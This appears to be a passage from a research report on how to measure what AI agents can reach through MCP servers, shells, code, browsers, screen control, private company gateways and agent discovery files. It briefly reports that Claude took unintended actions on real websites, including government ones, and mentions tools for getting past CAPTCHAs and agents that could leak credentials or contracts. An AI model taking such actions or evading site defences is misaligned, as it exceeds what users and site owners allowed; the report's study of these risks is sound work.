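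Measuring single calls also misses what calls do in combination. Anthropic scored each API call in isolation and could not reconstruct the longer sequences that calls belonged to. If an agent read a contract and later sent it in a message, each call could have received a low score. The message might be among the 0.8% of calls that appeared irreversible, but that figure would not show that the message contained the contract.

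The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. The median server in Afsar's sample had eight tools, so an agent with five such servers has 40 tools and 780 possible pairs. Doubling the servers to ten gives 80 tools and 3,160 pairs. Most pairs are harmless, so a researcher could check only for a few dangerous patterns, such as reading private data and sending it out.

Some of these patterns are visible in public code because one server can contain both tools. For example, some email servers both read and send messages, and a researcher could count such servers separately. When the two tools are on different servers, the combination exists only if someone connects both to the same agent, and no registry records those connections. In the contracts example, the messaging tool adds 50 to the weight of an agent with no other tools and 25,050 to that of an agent that can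 already read the contracts.

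## What agents reach through a shell, code, a browser or a screen

A payment tool has one job, so a researcher can estimate what a mistaken call would cost. A general-purpose tool instead opens an environment in which an agent can do much of what a person could. The four most important kinds let an agent type commands into a shell, run code it has written, operate a web browser, and control the mouse and keyboard of a whole computer. A registry counts each of these as one tool or a handful, but a single one can give an agent access to thousands of systems, including many that the registry doesn't list.

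An agent without a calendar integration could still move a meeting with Ariel to Thursday through a shell, code, a browser or a screen. The routes differ in what the agent sends, whose credentials it uses and what can stop it.

### Shell commands

A shell is a program that runs commands typed as text. An agent with a shell tool sends a line such as `gh pr merge 41`, which merges a proposed change into a project on GitHub, and gets back whatever the command prints. The same tool can run every other program on the machine. If the machine has internet access, the agent can also install more programs, or contact services directly with `curl`, a program for sending web requests.

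The commands usually run with the logins of the machine's owner. Haldar's *Skills, CLIs, and MCP* describes agents on a personal machine that is already signed in to the command-line tools of GitHub, Google Cloud and Cloudflare. The agents can use these tools without anyone approving a new set of scopes, so their granted reach is whatever the stored logins allow, including any logins the owner has forgotten about.

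An agent can learn an unfamiliar command-line tool by reading its help text and working through the subcommands, but it has to know that the tool exists. The blogger chrlschn (2026) points out that models have seen many examples of the popular tools in training and can often use them without instructions. If a company wrote a tool for its own use, someone has to describe it in a file that the agent reads.

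The operating system can block a command that tries to access something the user account isn't allowed to. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment with restricted files and network access, can also block a command, and a person can refuse to approve it. Stein notes that Claude Code lets users permit or block narrow tools but asks them to review riskier general-purpose calls, such as fetching data from a website. Those reviews become tedious as the calls multiply. The software developer Simon Willison considers a shell with internet access "fraught with risk" (Willison, *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest*, 2026).

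### Code that calls an API

An agent that can run code can write a short program that sends requests to a service's API, run it and read the reply, so it doesn't need a ready-made command. To move the meeting, the program would search the user's calendar for an event with Ariel and send the new time. One run might move 300 meetings this way, but a log of tool calls would show a single call to a tool with a name like `run_code`.

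The program needs a credential that the service accepts, usually an API key or an access token. If the key is in a file the program can read, the agent can use it for everything the key permits, and might also copy it into a message. Cloudflare, a web hosting and security company, describes a safer arrangement in its developer documentation. The agent's code receives a function that sends requests to the service but never receives the credential, and the sandbox blocks direct network access by default. Cloudflare warns that this does not replace authorisation, so someone still has to enforce permissions on the requests.

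Keys of this kind are fairly common. PostHog reports that personal API keys account for 16.1% of sign-ins to its MCP server, and OAuth for the rest. A user who gives an agent a key for an MCP server may also have enabled it to call the service's API from its own code. This works wherever the service has an API and the agent has a valid credential.

### A logged-in browser

Many services leave some functions out of their API, but almost all have a website. With a browser tool such as Microsoft's Playwright server, the agent sends instructions to open a page, click a button or type text, and receives the page's text or a picture of it. Google's MCP server for its calendar opens a service that Google owns, but Microsoft doesn't own most of the sites that agents visit through Playwright. You can therefore tell almost nothing from the Playwright server's name and publisher about which systems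 an agent will act on.

If the user has logged in to a site with that browser, the agent acts inside the user's session. The site receives the same cookies (small files that identify a logged-in user) as when the user clicks, and it normally can't give the agent narrower rights. A browser can therefore give the agent more access than a connector to the same account. For example, if the user grants Google's Calendar server only the read scopes, the agent can't move a meeting through that server. But if the agent can also use a browser in which the user is logged in to Google, it can move the meeting, delete it or open the user's email.

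Users can limit what an agent reaches through a browser by giving it a separate browser with few logins. An application can also block certain sites or ask for approval before a purchase, though it's hard to write a rule for every case. As Stein points out, an agent can use the same browser tool to download a necessary file or malware.

### Mouse and keyboard control

An agent that works through a screen receives a screenshot of the desktop and replies with an action, such as a click or a string of keystrokes. Software carries out the action and takes another screenshot, and this repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops. This works even with programs that have neither an API nor a website, such as an old bookkeeping program on an office computer.

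An agent that operates a desktop through the screen can use every program and account that is open there. Password prompts, locked screens and the limits of the user's account can stop it. Its own mistakes can stop it too, because it has to find each button by sight.

A desktop usually has a browser and a shell window, so an agent that can use the mouse and keyboard can also browse the web, run shell commands and execute code. A server with one tool for clicking and another for typing could, in principle, let an agent do almost everything the owner can do on the computer.

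### A small share of tools, a large share of downloads

Stein labelled each MCP server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose, counting browser use, computer use and running arbitrary code as general-purpose. General-purpose tools made up 14.3% of public tools but 45.4% of downloads. On average, a general-purpose tool had about five times as many downloads as a narrow-purpose one.

General-purpose servers' share of monthly downloads rose from 41% to 50% between November 2024 and February 2026, while their share of published servers stayed at about 21%. A count of published servers would have missed this change. Counting tools understates general-purpose servers even more, since Stein's figures imply that they average about six tools each, compared with about ten for narrow-purpose servers. It is unclear how far their share of downloads will rise. Stein's fitted curve levels off at 55%, but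 the confidence interval runs from 50% to 100%.

Most of these servers can act as well as read. Action capabilities were involved in 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers, while 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow-purpose. Stein infers that potentially consequential actions now take place in the least controlled environments. The downloads support the weaker conclusion that developers are equipping agents to act in those environments. Many developers use Playwright to test their own websites, where a wrong click may harm nobody.

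The labels are also fairly unreliable. Six experts agreed with the language model's label for 72% of servers, with a kappa of only 0.3, and Stein gave every tool on a server the same label. A database server that runs any query the agent writes could reasonably go in either group. Download counts also leave out the shells and browsers that come with products such as Claude Code, because nobody downloads those separately, so the share of agents' actions that go through general-purpose tools could easily be higher than 45%.

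Stein accepts that a count of tools can't show what agents do with general-purpose ones, and suggests tracking published skills instead. An agent that uses a browser for specialised work may need a skill, or set of written instructions, which would show what kind of work it is. But a skill takes even less effort to publish than a server, because it can be a single page of text.

### Thousands of operations behind two tools

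A provider can also include a general route in its own MCP server. Cloudflare's API has more than 2,500 endpoints, each for one operation, such as changing a firewall rule. The company first published separate MCP servers for individual products, each with a fixed set of tools, but it couldn't maintain enough of them by hand to cover the API. It then built a server for the whole API (Carey, *Code Mode*; InfoQ, 2026) with two tools, `search` and `execute`.

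The agent uses both tools by writing short pieces of JavaScript. In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website from a flood of hostile traffic. The agent sends `search` code that filters a description of the API, and gets back ten relevant operations. A second search finds the names of the settings for this type of attack. The agent then uses `execute` to list the protections already in place, and again to read the settings of two of them. This takes four tool calls in total. The agent could change those settings in the same way.

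Cloudflare chose this design to shorten the text that describes its tools to the model. Developers measure that text in tokens, which are fragments of words (unrelated to access tokens). Describing the two tools takes about 1,000 tokens, while describing every endpoint as a separate tool would take 1.17 million, or about 470 per endpoint. Carey notes that 1.17 million tokens is more than the most advanced models could process at once.

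The version with one tool per endpoint would have more than 2,500 tools and the actual server has two, although an agent could do the same things with either. Carey describes the larger version only for comparison, so Cloudflare's own count never fell by thousands. But if a provider with 300 tools for 300 operations switched to the two-tool design, its tool count would fall by 99% and its server count would stay at one, while an agent with the same permissions could still carry out all 300 operations.

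The count can also stay the same while reach grows. When Cloudflare adds a product to its API, the two existing tools cover the new product immediately.

As with the calendar server, what an agent can reach depends on the permissions its user grants when connecting. With the same two tools, one user's agent might only be able to read traffic statistics, while another's can redirect a company's entire website.

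Landgraf (2026), in *Give your agent Neon tools*, reports that the database company Neon expanded its MCP server from 33 tools to 104 in September 2026. Most of the new tools cover operations in Neon's management API, which agents could already use if they had an API key and could run code. The expansion therefore helped agents that rely on the MCP server much more than those that write their own code. Landgraf considers a long tool list practical now because applications can search a server's tools and load only the descriptions they need.

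Neon's server now has 52 times as many tools as Cloudflare's, although Cloudflare's API has far more operations. A single tool can also combine several API operations. One Neon tool creates a branch (a separate copy of a database), attaches computing power to it and fetches the connection details, which would take an agent three requests if it called the API directly.

### Why agents with a shell still use MCP

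If a shell and an API key can replace a dedicated integration, agents that have both might be expected to stop using MCP. Willison argued in *Comment* (2026) that coding agents with unrestricted internet access have almost no reason to use it. But Neon's own usage figures, reported in *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI*, point the other way:

| Route to Neon | Growth in calls, December 2025 to October 2026 | Growth in daily users |
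|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 79-fold | 36-fold |
| Command-line tool | 21-fold | 25-fold |

The MCP server now has about twice as many daily users as the command-line tool. Given the growth rates, it must already have had about 1.4 times as many in December 2025. Calls per daily user roughly doubled on the MCP server and fell slightly on the command-line tool.

Landgraf attributes the MCP server's faster growth to applications showing the model the tools of every connected server, whereas a command-line tool "only gets used if the model remembers it exists". Neon's published skills steer agents towards the command-line tool, so someone who tracked those skills to find out how agents reach Neon would have got the wrong answer.

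Part of the growth probably has a simpler cause, which is that many people using ChatGPT and Claude Desktop have no shell with Neon's command-line tool installed. Those two apps made 46% of the calls to Neon's MCP server in October. But Codex, Claude Code and Cursor, which can all run shell commands, made another 42%, and Claude Code is also PostHog's busiest client. These agents could have used a command or written their own requests, so Landgraf's explanation fits their calls better.

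The comparison also leaves out agents that call Neon's API from their own code. In October, 28% of function deployments, in which users put programs on Neon's servers, came through the MCP server, and the other 72% came from people or agents using other routes. MCP records would therefore omit most of these deployments, even though MCP use is growing fast at Neon. A catalogue can also omit the server itself. APIs.io, the API catalogue that reported Neon's figures, had not yet recorded that Neon has an MCP server.

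Organisations have other reasons to prefer MCP. Willison (2026) lists control over which services an agent can contact, a way to keep API keys from the agent, a simple screen for connecting accounts, and good logs. He also quotes a forum comment by Sean Lynch, who says MCP's real value is keeping the login process away from the agent. An organisation that wants these controls has reason to choose a dedicated integration, while someone experimenting at home may be happy with a shell. Integration counts therefore probably capture agents' more tightly controlled access better than the rest of what they can reach.

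Developers are also combining the routes. Earendil used to advertise that its coding agent, Pi, did not support MCP. Earendil's *You Said No MCP!* (2026) announced in September that Pi now supports it, with a sandbox in which the agent can combine several MCP calls in code. Such actions belong to both the code route and the MCP route, so a researcher who adds up the two would count them twice.

### How often agents succeed on a screen

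Access to a screen is of limited use to an agent that clicks the wrong buttons. OSWorld, a common test of computer use, has 369 tasks on real desktop systems. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled scores for OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0%, its Claude Opus 4.8 83.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a shell, the same three models scored 84.3%, 82.7% and 83.4%. The tasks in the two tests differ too much to show whether agents are more reliable with a screen or a shell, but on short tasks agents now succeed most of the time with either.

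OSWorld's tasks take agents fewer than 30 steps on average. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) average more than 250 steps, and most involve at least two applications or services. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error would complete 74% of 30-step tasks but only 8% of 250-step tasks. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the drop should be smaller, but a high score on short tasks doesn't guarantee success on long ones.

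More recent tests suggest that agents are still unreliable at demanding work. Vellum, an AI company, reports that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 55.8% on the benchmark the company considers closest to real work in a terminal. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two newest (those in the title), met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. These tasks require more than operating a computer, so not all of the failures are evidence that agents use computers poorly.

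An agent that can control a phone can also reach services that have an app but no usable website. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes AndroidWorld, an established test of phone use, as nearly saturated for specialised agents on simple, single-app tasks. A newer test, MobileWorld, has 201 tasks that average 27.8 steps and often require several apps.

An agent that fails at a task can still change an outside system, for example by rebooking a flight for the wrong date. Success rates are therefore a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do through a route, even though they are a good guide to how useful the route is.

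### Logins, bot blocking and site terms

The researchers host all 31 websites in OSWorld 2.0 themselves. This keeps the test conditions stable, but it means that agents don't face the defences of sites run by other companies. Those defences can stop even an agent that operates a browser perfectly.

A login is the simplest barrier. Without the user's password or an open session, an agent can reach only a site's public pages. Some sites also send a code to the user's phone before a sensitive step, so a person has to take part unless the agent can read the code. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require human authentication for large transfers and legal registrations.

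To block bots, a site has to guess whether a visitor is a person. It might look for unusually fast clicks or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software. Developers have built tools to get past these checks, and the classification Stein used has a category for tools that handle logins and CAPTCHAs. Stein also warns that agents may be hard to tell apart from human users, and some researchers have proposed giving agents IDs to address this.

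A site's terms of use may forbid automated access, but they don't block requests. The owner has to detect the agent and then close the account or take legal action. Terms therefore restrain an established company more than an anonymous user. Other sites welcome agents and publish files describing what agents can do there.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. A count of integrations would not have shown that agents could reach those sites through a general route. Nor would it reflect changes in sites' defences. If a large airline started blocking agents, every agent that books its flights through a browser would lose that access, but the number of integrations listed in registries would stay the same.

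## Private connectors and internal servers inside organisations

An agent may look up employees' pay through a server on the company's own network. The company has little reason to publish that server, and the official MCP Registry doesn't accept servers that run only on private networks. Public counts therefore miss such integrations. Evidence about them comes mostly from companies that describe their own systems and from security firms that monitor their customers.

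### How an organisation connects its agents

Cloudflare's *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026) describes how employees at one company give agents access to an internal system. An employee first gets approval from an AI governance team, then copies a template, writes the tool definitions and deploys the server to a company web address. The template blocks write operations by default and logs calls. Staff sign in with their ordinary company login, and the login system can also check their device or location.

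As the servers multiplied, employees had trouble finding them, so Cloudflare put a gateway in front of them. The gateway passes calls between agents and servers, checks who is calling and keeps a log. Employees connect an AI application to it once and then see every server they are allowed to use. Administrators choose which tools each group gets. On the server for the company's code, for example, finance staff might get only the tools that read the code, while engineers also get the tools that change it.

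Some organisations also keep a private registry of approved servers. Tan Wang, a software engineer at Pinterest, describes one that shows each server's owner, security status and tools. Before an agent calls a server, the AI application can check the registry to see whether the user has permission. Employees see no separate consent screen because Pinterest reuses their existing login session. MCP gained support for company-managed authorisation in June 2026, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky.

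These parts drop out of a public count at different points.

| Part | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's connector | Its listing in a public directory | Which organisations use it, and with what permissions |
| Internal server | Usually nothing | The server, its tools and the system behind it |
| Private registry | Nothing, unless the organisation publishes it | The approved servers and their owners |
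| Gateway | At most a web address | The tools behind it, and the calls it allows or blocks |
| Central login | Nothing about permissions | Which people and agents may use each server |

An internal server may also start as a copy of a public one. A public count then includes the original once, no matter how many companies run private versions of it.

### Sierra's gateway, week by week

The most detailed account with numbers is persistent.info's *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary* (2026). Sierra, which builds AI agents for other companies, assigned about one and a half engineers to an internal gateway in the spring of 2026. In the first week, the gateway's only tool showed users their own identity and access level. A week later, agents could use Linear (a project tracker), Slack, GitHub and Sierra's data warehouse.

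| Time | Services connected | Staff using the gateway each week |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | One person |
| Week 2 | 6 | A few dozen |
| Week 3 | 6 | 12% |
| Week 4 | 12 | 54% |
| Week 6 | 17 | 80% |
| Week 9 | 26 | 85% |
| Week 13 | 40 | 86% |
| July 2026 | 45 | 89% |

Even inside one company, the number of services was a poor guide to how widely staff used the gateway. The number stayed at six when Sierra opened the gateway to more staff in week 3. It more than doubled from week 6 to week 13, but the share of staff using the gateway rose by only six percentage points.

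A public count would include almost none of this. GitHub already publishes a server, so Sierra's connection to it adds nothing to the total, and the tools for the data warehouse never appear in a public registry. Public tool lists are also an unreliable guide to the suppliers' services, because Sierra added its own tools to some of those services, a few based on reverse-engineered APIs, and blocked or replaced tools it considered dangerous.

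Sierra's staff work with sensitive data from many customers, and the engineers worried that an agent might copy one customer's internal procedures into another's project. The gateway therefore checks what each tool returns. Ordinary code first lists the customers the data might concern, a fast model shortens the list, and a slower model decides which customer it is and how sensitive the data are. If an agent has already read sensitive data about one customer, the gateway blocks similar data about another for the rest of the session, unless the user approves the access separately. An agent's granted reach can therefore shrink during a task because of what it has read, and a list of tools or scopes would not show this.

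Agents also spent a long time searching the hundreds of tools on GitHub's server. Sierra instead let its coding agent, Pinecone, use GitHub's command-line tool with a token that can only read certain repositories. Through the shell, Pinecone had narrower rights than a full set of MCP tools would have given it.

Private integrations are now as easy to build as public ones. Pinecone wrote 78% of the gateway's code changes in week 9. A keen user of Google Tasks had Pinecone add the whole service to the gateway. In total, 33 people have contributed code to the gateway.

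### Figures from other companies

Several larger companies have published numbers. Cloudflare's *The AI engineering stack we built internally* (2026) gives totals for its servers, and Stripe's *Minions* describes a central server called Toolshed. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Duolingo Built an AI Slackbot With 180+ MCP Tools* and *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* are based on talks at a 2026 developer conference.

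| Company | Private integrations | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 13 servers with at least 182 tools | 3,683 monthly users of AI coding tools |
| Duolingo | 30 servers with more than 300 tools | More than 250 weekly users |
| Pinterest | Several servers, including Presto, Spark and Airflow | 66,000 calls a month by 844 users |
| Stripe | One server with more than 400 tools | Hundreds of agents |
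| Uber | A gateway to more than 10,000 services | 60,000 agent runs a week |

The units are no more comparable than those of the public registries. Duolingo has 30 times as many servers as Stripe but fewer tools. Uber's figure of 10,000 counts all the services at the company. Its gateway can generate tools for them automatically, but each service's owner decides which tools agents get, so agents may be able to use far fewer services. Cloudflare's user count may include people who did not call MCP tools. Wang dates Pinterest's figures to January 2025, when MCP was two months old. Wang probably meant January 2026, because sysdesign-wiki's *Building an MCP Ecosystem at Pinterest* (2026) dates the post to March 2026.

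Cloudflare's catalogue of its own systems gives some idea of how much remains unconnected. It lists 2,055 services and 1,302 databases, compared with 13 MCP servers. One of those servers lets agents search the catalogue, so an agent can find out who owns any of the services, but not necessarily operate them.

At Duolingo, use grew without any growth in servers. The company had standardised its 30 servers by August 2025, but few employees used them, because each person still had to set up the connection. In September Duolingo built a Slack app that came with the connections already in place. About 20 people used it in the first week and more than 250, or 30% of the company, by April 2026. Something similar happened at Workato, a software company with 1,000 employees. Nordic APIs reports that staff went from 150–200 Claude chats a day to about 1,000 once Workato connected servers that could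 only read. (Nordic APIs calls this a 700% rise, but the figures work out at 400–570%.)

One private tool can also affect many agents. Elezea's *Toolshed blueprints and why good agents need good devex* (2026) quotes a post in which Stripe says that a tool added to Toolshed is immediately available to hundreds of agents. Stripe limits agents to selected subsets of the tools, so a new tool becomes available to the whole fleet but is granted to only some agents.

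These companies volunteered their figures, and all of them are technology firms with unusually strong engineering teams. Cloudflare also sells the products it describes. The wider evidence is thinner, but it also suggests that much of the use is inside companies. *Building MCP servers in the real world* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2025) includes accounts from 46 software engineers and an interview with Jeremiah Lowin, who created FastMCP, a popular framework for building servers. Lowin estimated that perhaps ten public servers get heavy use and found that many companies launch servers only for their own staff. In Lowin's experience, the typical user wants to query a company's data warehouse. Lowin gave no count to support this impression, which may exaggerate the private share because the customers of Lowin's own company are mostly internal teams.

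### Banks and public bodies

Banks publish far less about their internal servers. ZenML's *Adopting Model Context Protocol (MCP) in Financial Services for AI System Integration* (2026) summarises a discussion in which Saxo Bank, Bloomberg and the financial services company Evergreen Wealth reported having systems in production. They use MCP mainly as an internal layer between agents and company data, but the summary does not give the number of servers.

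A survey suggests that such firms were exceptional. Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Financial Services 2026* (2026) found that 3% of respondents in the industry used MCP in production and 12% had a formal pilot. The sample was 100 senior technical leaders, so the 3% is three people. Even if Stacklok had chosen them at random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 8%. A third said they hosted their servers mostly on their own premises or in a private cloud, compared with a fifth across all the industries surveyed. Since at most 15% had a pilot or production system, many of these answers must refer to informal experiments or plans. Stacklok sells a platform for managing MCP servers, and such a low figure does little to promote it, which makes the figure somewhat easier to believe.

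The City of San Francisco publishes its own registry, in the same format as the official one. It has 11 entries, all for suppliers' products such as GitHub, Slack and Snowflake. One entry covers more than 30 servers from Amazon Web Services and another covers 13 from Cloudflare, so the list represents more than 50 servers. None of the entries covers the city's own systems, such as those for tax or building permits, and the registry doesn't show which departments use the servers or with what permissions. If many public bodies published such lists, though, researchers could see which suppliers' products institutions have selected.

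### Estimates from security companies

Security companies can see servers that their customers' managers have missed. They also sell products for finding these servers, which is a reason to prefer their counts of observed servers to their extrapolations.

Pluto Security's *The MCP Debrief*, which uses data from employees' machines, found a median of 288 distinct servers per organisation and three per machine. Pluto's customers wanted help managing such servers, so they may well have more of them than most organisations. The 288 also includes both public packages and internal servers, so it doesn't count only the servers that registries miss.

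Clutch Security estimated in December 2025 that a typical organisation of 10,000 people has 3,056 MCP servers. NHI Mgmt Group's *MCP Servers Under the Microscope* explains that this assumes 15.28% of employees run about two servers each. If 500 employees install the same GitHub server, this method counts it 500 times, so the figure measures installations and is a poor measure of how many systems agents can reach. Clutch classed 38% of the servers as unofficial, which NHI Mgmt Group's *MCP server sprawl is exposing enterprise credentials at scale* describes as packages from unknown authors. Such packages can be in every public registry, and an employer may have approved them.

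Netskope (2026), which monitors its customers' network traffic, found that MCP users rose by 250% and transactions by 375% in ten weeks. These figures cover only servers on the internet, not those on the user's machine or inside the organisation's network, so they are better evidence about suppliers' connectors than about internal systems.

Some reports about company risk contain no data from inside companies. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an Ox Security study of 15,465 servers, all from three public registries. The study found that over 2% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere. This is a danger to anyone still connected to them, but the registries don't show whether anyone is.

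Even a company with full access to its own machines can struggle to count its servers. Microsoft is combining signals from laptops, code repositories, programming tools and its gateway into one inventory, and describes complete coverage as a goal.

### What the private servers connect to

Private servers matter mostly because of the systems they let agents reach. Engineers who wrote to Orosz and Nilsson had connected agents to customers' bookings and refunds at a travel company, and were building a server for aircraft requirements at an aviation firm. GuidePoint Security scanned the internet for MCP servers that organisations had left open by mistake, and found some that gave access to SAP, Salesforce and ServiceNow, which companies use for work such as payroll, sales records and internal support. dope.security's *MCP Servers Are the New Shadow IT* reports connections to services that store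 signed contracts, personnel documents and financial reports.

An agent can reach a company's payroll through a publicly listed SAP server only after the company installs the server and supplies a credential. That setup leaves no public record.

Not all private servers are powerful. Many of the examples that Orosz and Nilsson collected only search documentation or look up which team owns a service. Companies also restrict the more sensitive servers. Uber blocks agents from writing to critical services, and Duolingo's app asks a person to approve any change outside Slack. Stripe runs its coding agents on machines with no connection to production systems or the internet. At Pinterest, only approved business groups can use the server that queries sensitive data, although it is reachable from a chat tool that most employees use. A complete but unweighted count of private servers would have the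 same weakness as a count of public ones.

### What a lower bound can and can't establish

After a researcher removes dead and duplicate entries, a public count is a lower bound on the integrations available to agents as a whole, because private servers can only add to the total. No single agent could use all of these integrations, since one company's agents normally can't connect to another company's internal servers.

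The same count is not a lower bound on granted reach, because it includes servers that nobody has connected to an agent. Suppose there are 20,000 distinct, working public servers, and people have connected only 1,000 of them. If organisations also run 5,000 private servers, all connected, then 25,000 servers are available and 6,000 are connected. The public count is lower than the number available but more than three times the number connected. If there were 50,000 private servers instead, 51,000 servers would be connected and the public count would be far too low. The public count is 20,000 in both cases, so it can't show whether granted reach is higher or lower.

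The number of public servers is a lower bound on the total, but its growth rate can overstate how fast the total is growing. If public servers double from 20,000 to 40,000 while private ones stay at 50,000, the total rises by only 29%, from 70,000 to 90,000.

It is uncertain whether private servers grow in step with public ones. At four of Pluto's customers, the number of distinct servers on employees' machines grew by 72% to 98% between May and August 2026. Schipper's public index grew by roughly 80% over June, July and August, if July's additions fell between June's and August's. These similar rates are only weak evidence that private and public servers grow together, because some of the servers on employees' machines are public packages and four customers are a tiny sample.

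Easier coding and better support in AI applications should increase the number of both public and private servers, but other changes affect the two counts differently. One engineer told Orosz and Nilsson that a startup had built its own server for Rollbar, an error-tracking service, because no official one existed. When a supplier publishes an official server, companies can retire their private versions, which adds one to the public count and can lower the private count. Growth in a company's private servers must also slow once agents can use most of its systems, as may already be happening at Duolingo. Developers, however, can keep publishing near-copies of public servers indefinitely.

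### What operators could disclose

The companies that run gateways could measure the share of servers in use that are absent from public registries. An operator could count the distinct servers that answered at least one call in a month, compare their addresses with the registries, and publish the share with no match. If 7,000 of an operator's 10,000 active servers had no match, public counts would omit 70% of the servers in that group. The result would not hold for all organisations, and it would leave out local servers that bypass the gateway.

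Operators could count tool calls without reading customers' data. According to Pluto Security, each request's header has included the tool's name since the July 2026 version of MCP. A gateway can therefore count calls by tool without opening the message. Tool names can reveal secrets, such as an unannounced product, so operators would need to publish counts only for broad groups, such as payroll or customer records, split into reading and writing. They would also need to leave out any group with fewer than, say, 20 customers.

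AI providers could publish similar shares for the connectors that business customers add by address. Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls came close to this by reporting, without naming customers, the share of calls that seemed irreversible. Providers know less about the tools behind a company's internal gateway. If Cloudflare connects four of its internal servers through its gateway in text-saving mode, the model receives descriptions of two general tools instead of the 52 behind them, so a provider that counted tool descriptions would miss all 52.

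## Agent-to-agent endpoints and discovery files on websites

A company can open a service to outside agents without listing it in any registry by putting a discovery file, a machine-readable description of what the site offers agents, on its own website. Most discovery files have a fixed address, so a crawler can request the same address on millions of domains and count how many return a file. This count could reveal integrations that the registries miss, but a site may have a discovery file without a service that an agent can use.

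### What a crawler looks for

| File or feature | Address on the site | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | `/.well-known/agent-card.json` | An agent's identity, skills, addresses and login method | Standard; version 1.0 dates from March 2026 |
| MCP server card | `/.well-known/mcp/server-card.json` | A server's tools, address and login requirements | Draft proposal in April 2026 |
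| API catalogue | `/.well-known/api-catalog` | Links to the site's APIs and their documentation | Published internet standard (RFC 9727) |
| llms.txt | `/llms.txt` | A summary of the site and links to its main pages | Informal proposal from September 2024 |
| WebMCP | None, because the tools are in the page's own code | Tools for an agent in the user's browser | Proposed browser standard in April 2026 |

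Websites were using all five in late 2026, including the drafts.

Suppose a user's assistant needs to book a flight through a travel company's agent. The assistant requests the card from the company's domain, and its model reads the agent's skill descriptions to decide whether the agent suits the job. The assistant then sends a task to the first address on the card that uses a connection method it supports. The company's agent reports its progress, can pause to ask for more information or a login, and then returns a result. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the assistant never sees the other agent's tools, memory or internal plan.

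An MCP server card lets an agent learn about a server's tools before connecting to it. An API catalogue covers ordinary APIs, which an agent that writes code can call directly. Jesus and Morrison compare llms.txt to a reading list in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score*. The file neither expands nor restricts what an agent can reach.

WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an agent running in the user's browser. An airline's page might offer a tool for choosing a seat, so that the agent doesn't have to find the right button. In April, API Evangelist (2026) described WebMCP as a proposal from the makers of Chrome and Edge that worked only if the user switched on an experimental setting. To find these tools reliably, a crawler has to load each page and run its code.

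### Agent cards and supporting companies

Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, and API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reports that the protocol's specification has 25,221 GitHub stars. Neither number measures how many agents an outsider can contact, since a company can support a protocol without running a public agent. Counts of agent cards are better evidence of this, and they are far lower.

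Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, requested an A2A agent card from each of 36.1 million registered domains taken from a March 2026 web archive. They found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. To be valid, a card needed all eight fields that A2A requires.

Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, searched the 22,341 hosts named in the API catalogue APIs.io in July 2026. Of these, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers had a card. This rate of about 0.3% is more than 300 times the rate across all domains, as expected for companies that publish APIs.

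Lane also searched more widely on each site, checking developer portals and documentation sites as well as main domains. Lane found 15 of the 65 cards at an older address, `/.well-known/agent.json`, which A2A replaced in July 2025. Atlassian's *Agent Card schema* (2026) lists the company's card at the old address too, on the subdomain a2a.atlassian.com. A crawler that tried only the new address on atlassian.com would miss it.

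Outsiders can't read some cards. Elastic's *Get A2A agent card* describes a separate card for each agent, at a non-standard address that only users with the right privilege can open. Corti's *Agent cards* describes cards that are at the standard location but require a login token. Companies can also share agents only with their partners. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a supply-chain group whose members' logistics agents can find one another without being visible to the public. The 310 cards are therefore a lower bound, and we can't tell from them how many private agents exist.

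Neither study reports sending the agents a task, so both counted cards rather than live endpoints. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, recommends checking that the card exists and has the right structure, sending a short message to the address on it, and then connecting a second agent and having it complete at least one skill. A count of agents that passed the last check would be much better evidence of reach.

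Lane graded the cards' structure and found that only ten of the 65 met every requirement of version 1.0, while 41 had a serious fault. Some of these faults were probably errors in the test, so the number of valid cards was probably higher than ten. Lane marked cards down for using the `supportedInterfaces` field, which version 1.0 requires, and for lacking a web address at the top level, which version 1.0 moved into that field. Other faults were real, such as listing capabilities in the wrong format.

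Some of the cards point to MCP servers instead of A2A agents, including those published by Pydantic, a software company, and Phish.in, an archive of concert recordings. Lane thinks companies use the card because it is the best-known way to describe a service to agents, whichever protocol the service uses. Adding agent cards to a list of MCP servers would count these services twice. Counting addresses would also overcount, because one agent can have several. A sample card that Ghumare reproduces has six entries at four addresses, all for the same agent.

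### What crawls of popular sites found

Cloudflare scans the 200,000 most visited domains every week, leaving out those that agents have little reason to use, such as ad servers. In April 2026, Jesus and Morrison reported that fewer than 15 sites in the scan had an MCP server card or an API catalogue. By 23 November, 878 had a server card and 1,077 had an API catalogue, according to LLMBase's *Agent Standards* (2026), which republishes Cloudflare's data.

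Both figures had risen by about 60% in the six weeks since 12 October. They are raw counts of domains, as Cloudflare's *Get agent readiness summary* explains, so they also rise when a scan covers more sites. But the number of sites with robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers that most sites have had for years, rose by only 9% over the same period, so a larger sample explains little of the growth. If 78% of scanned sites still had robots.txt, as in April, the November scan covered about 127,000 sites and found server cards on 0.7% of them.

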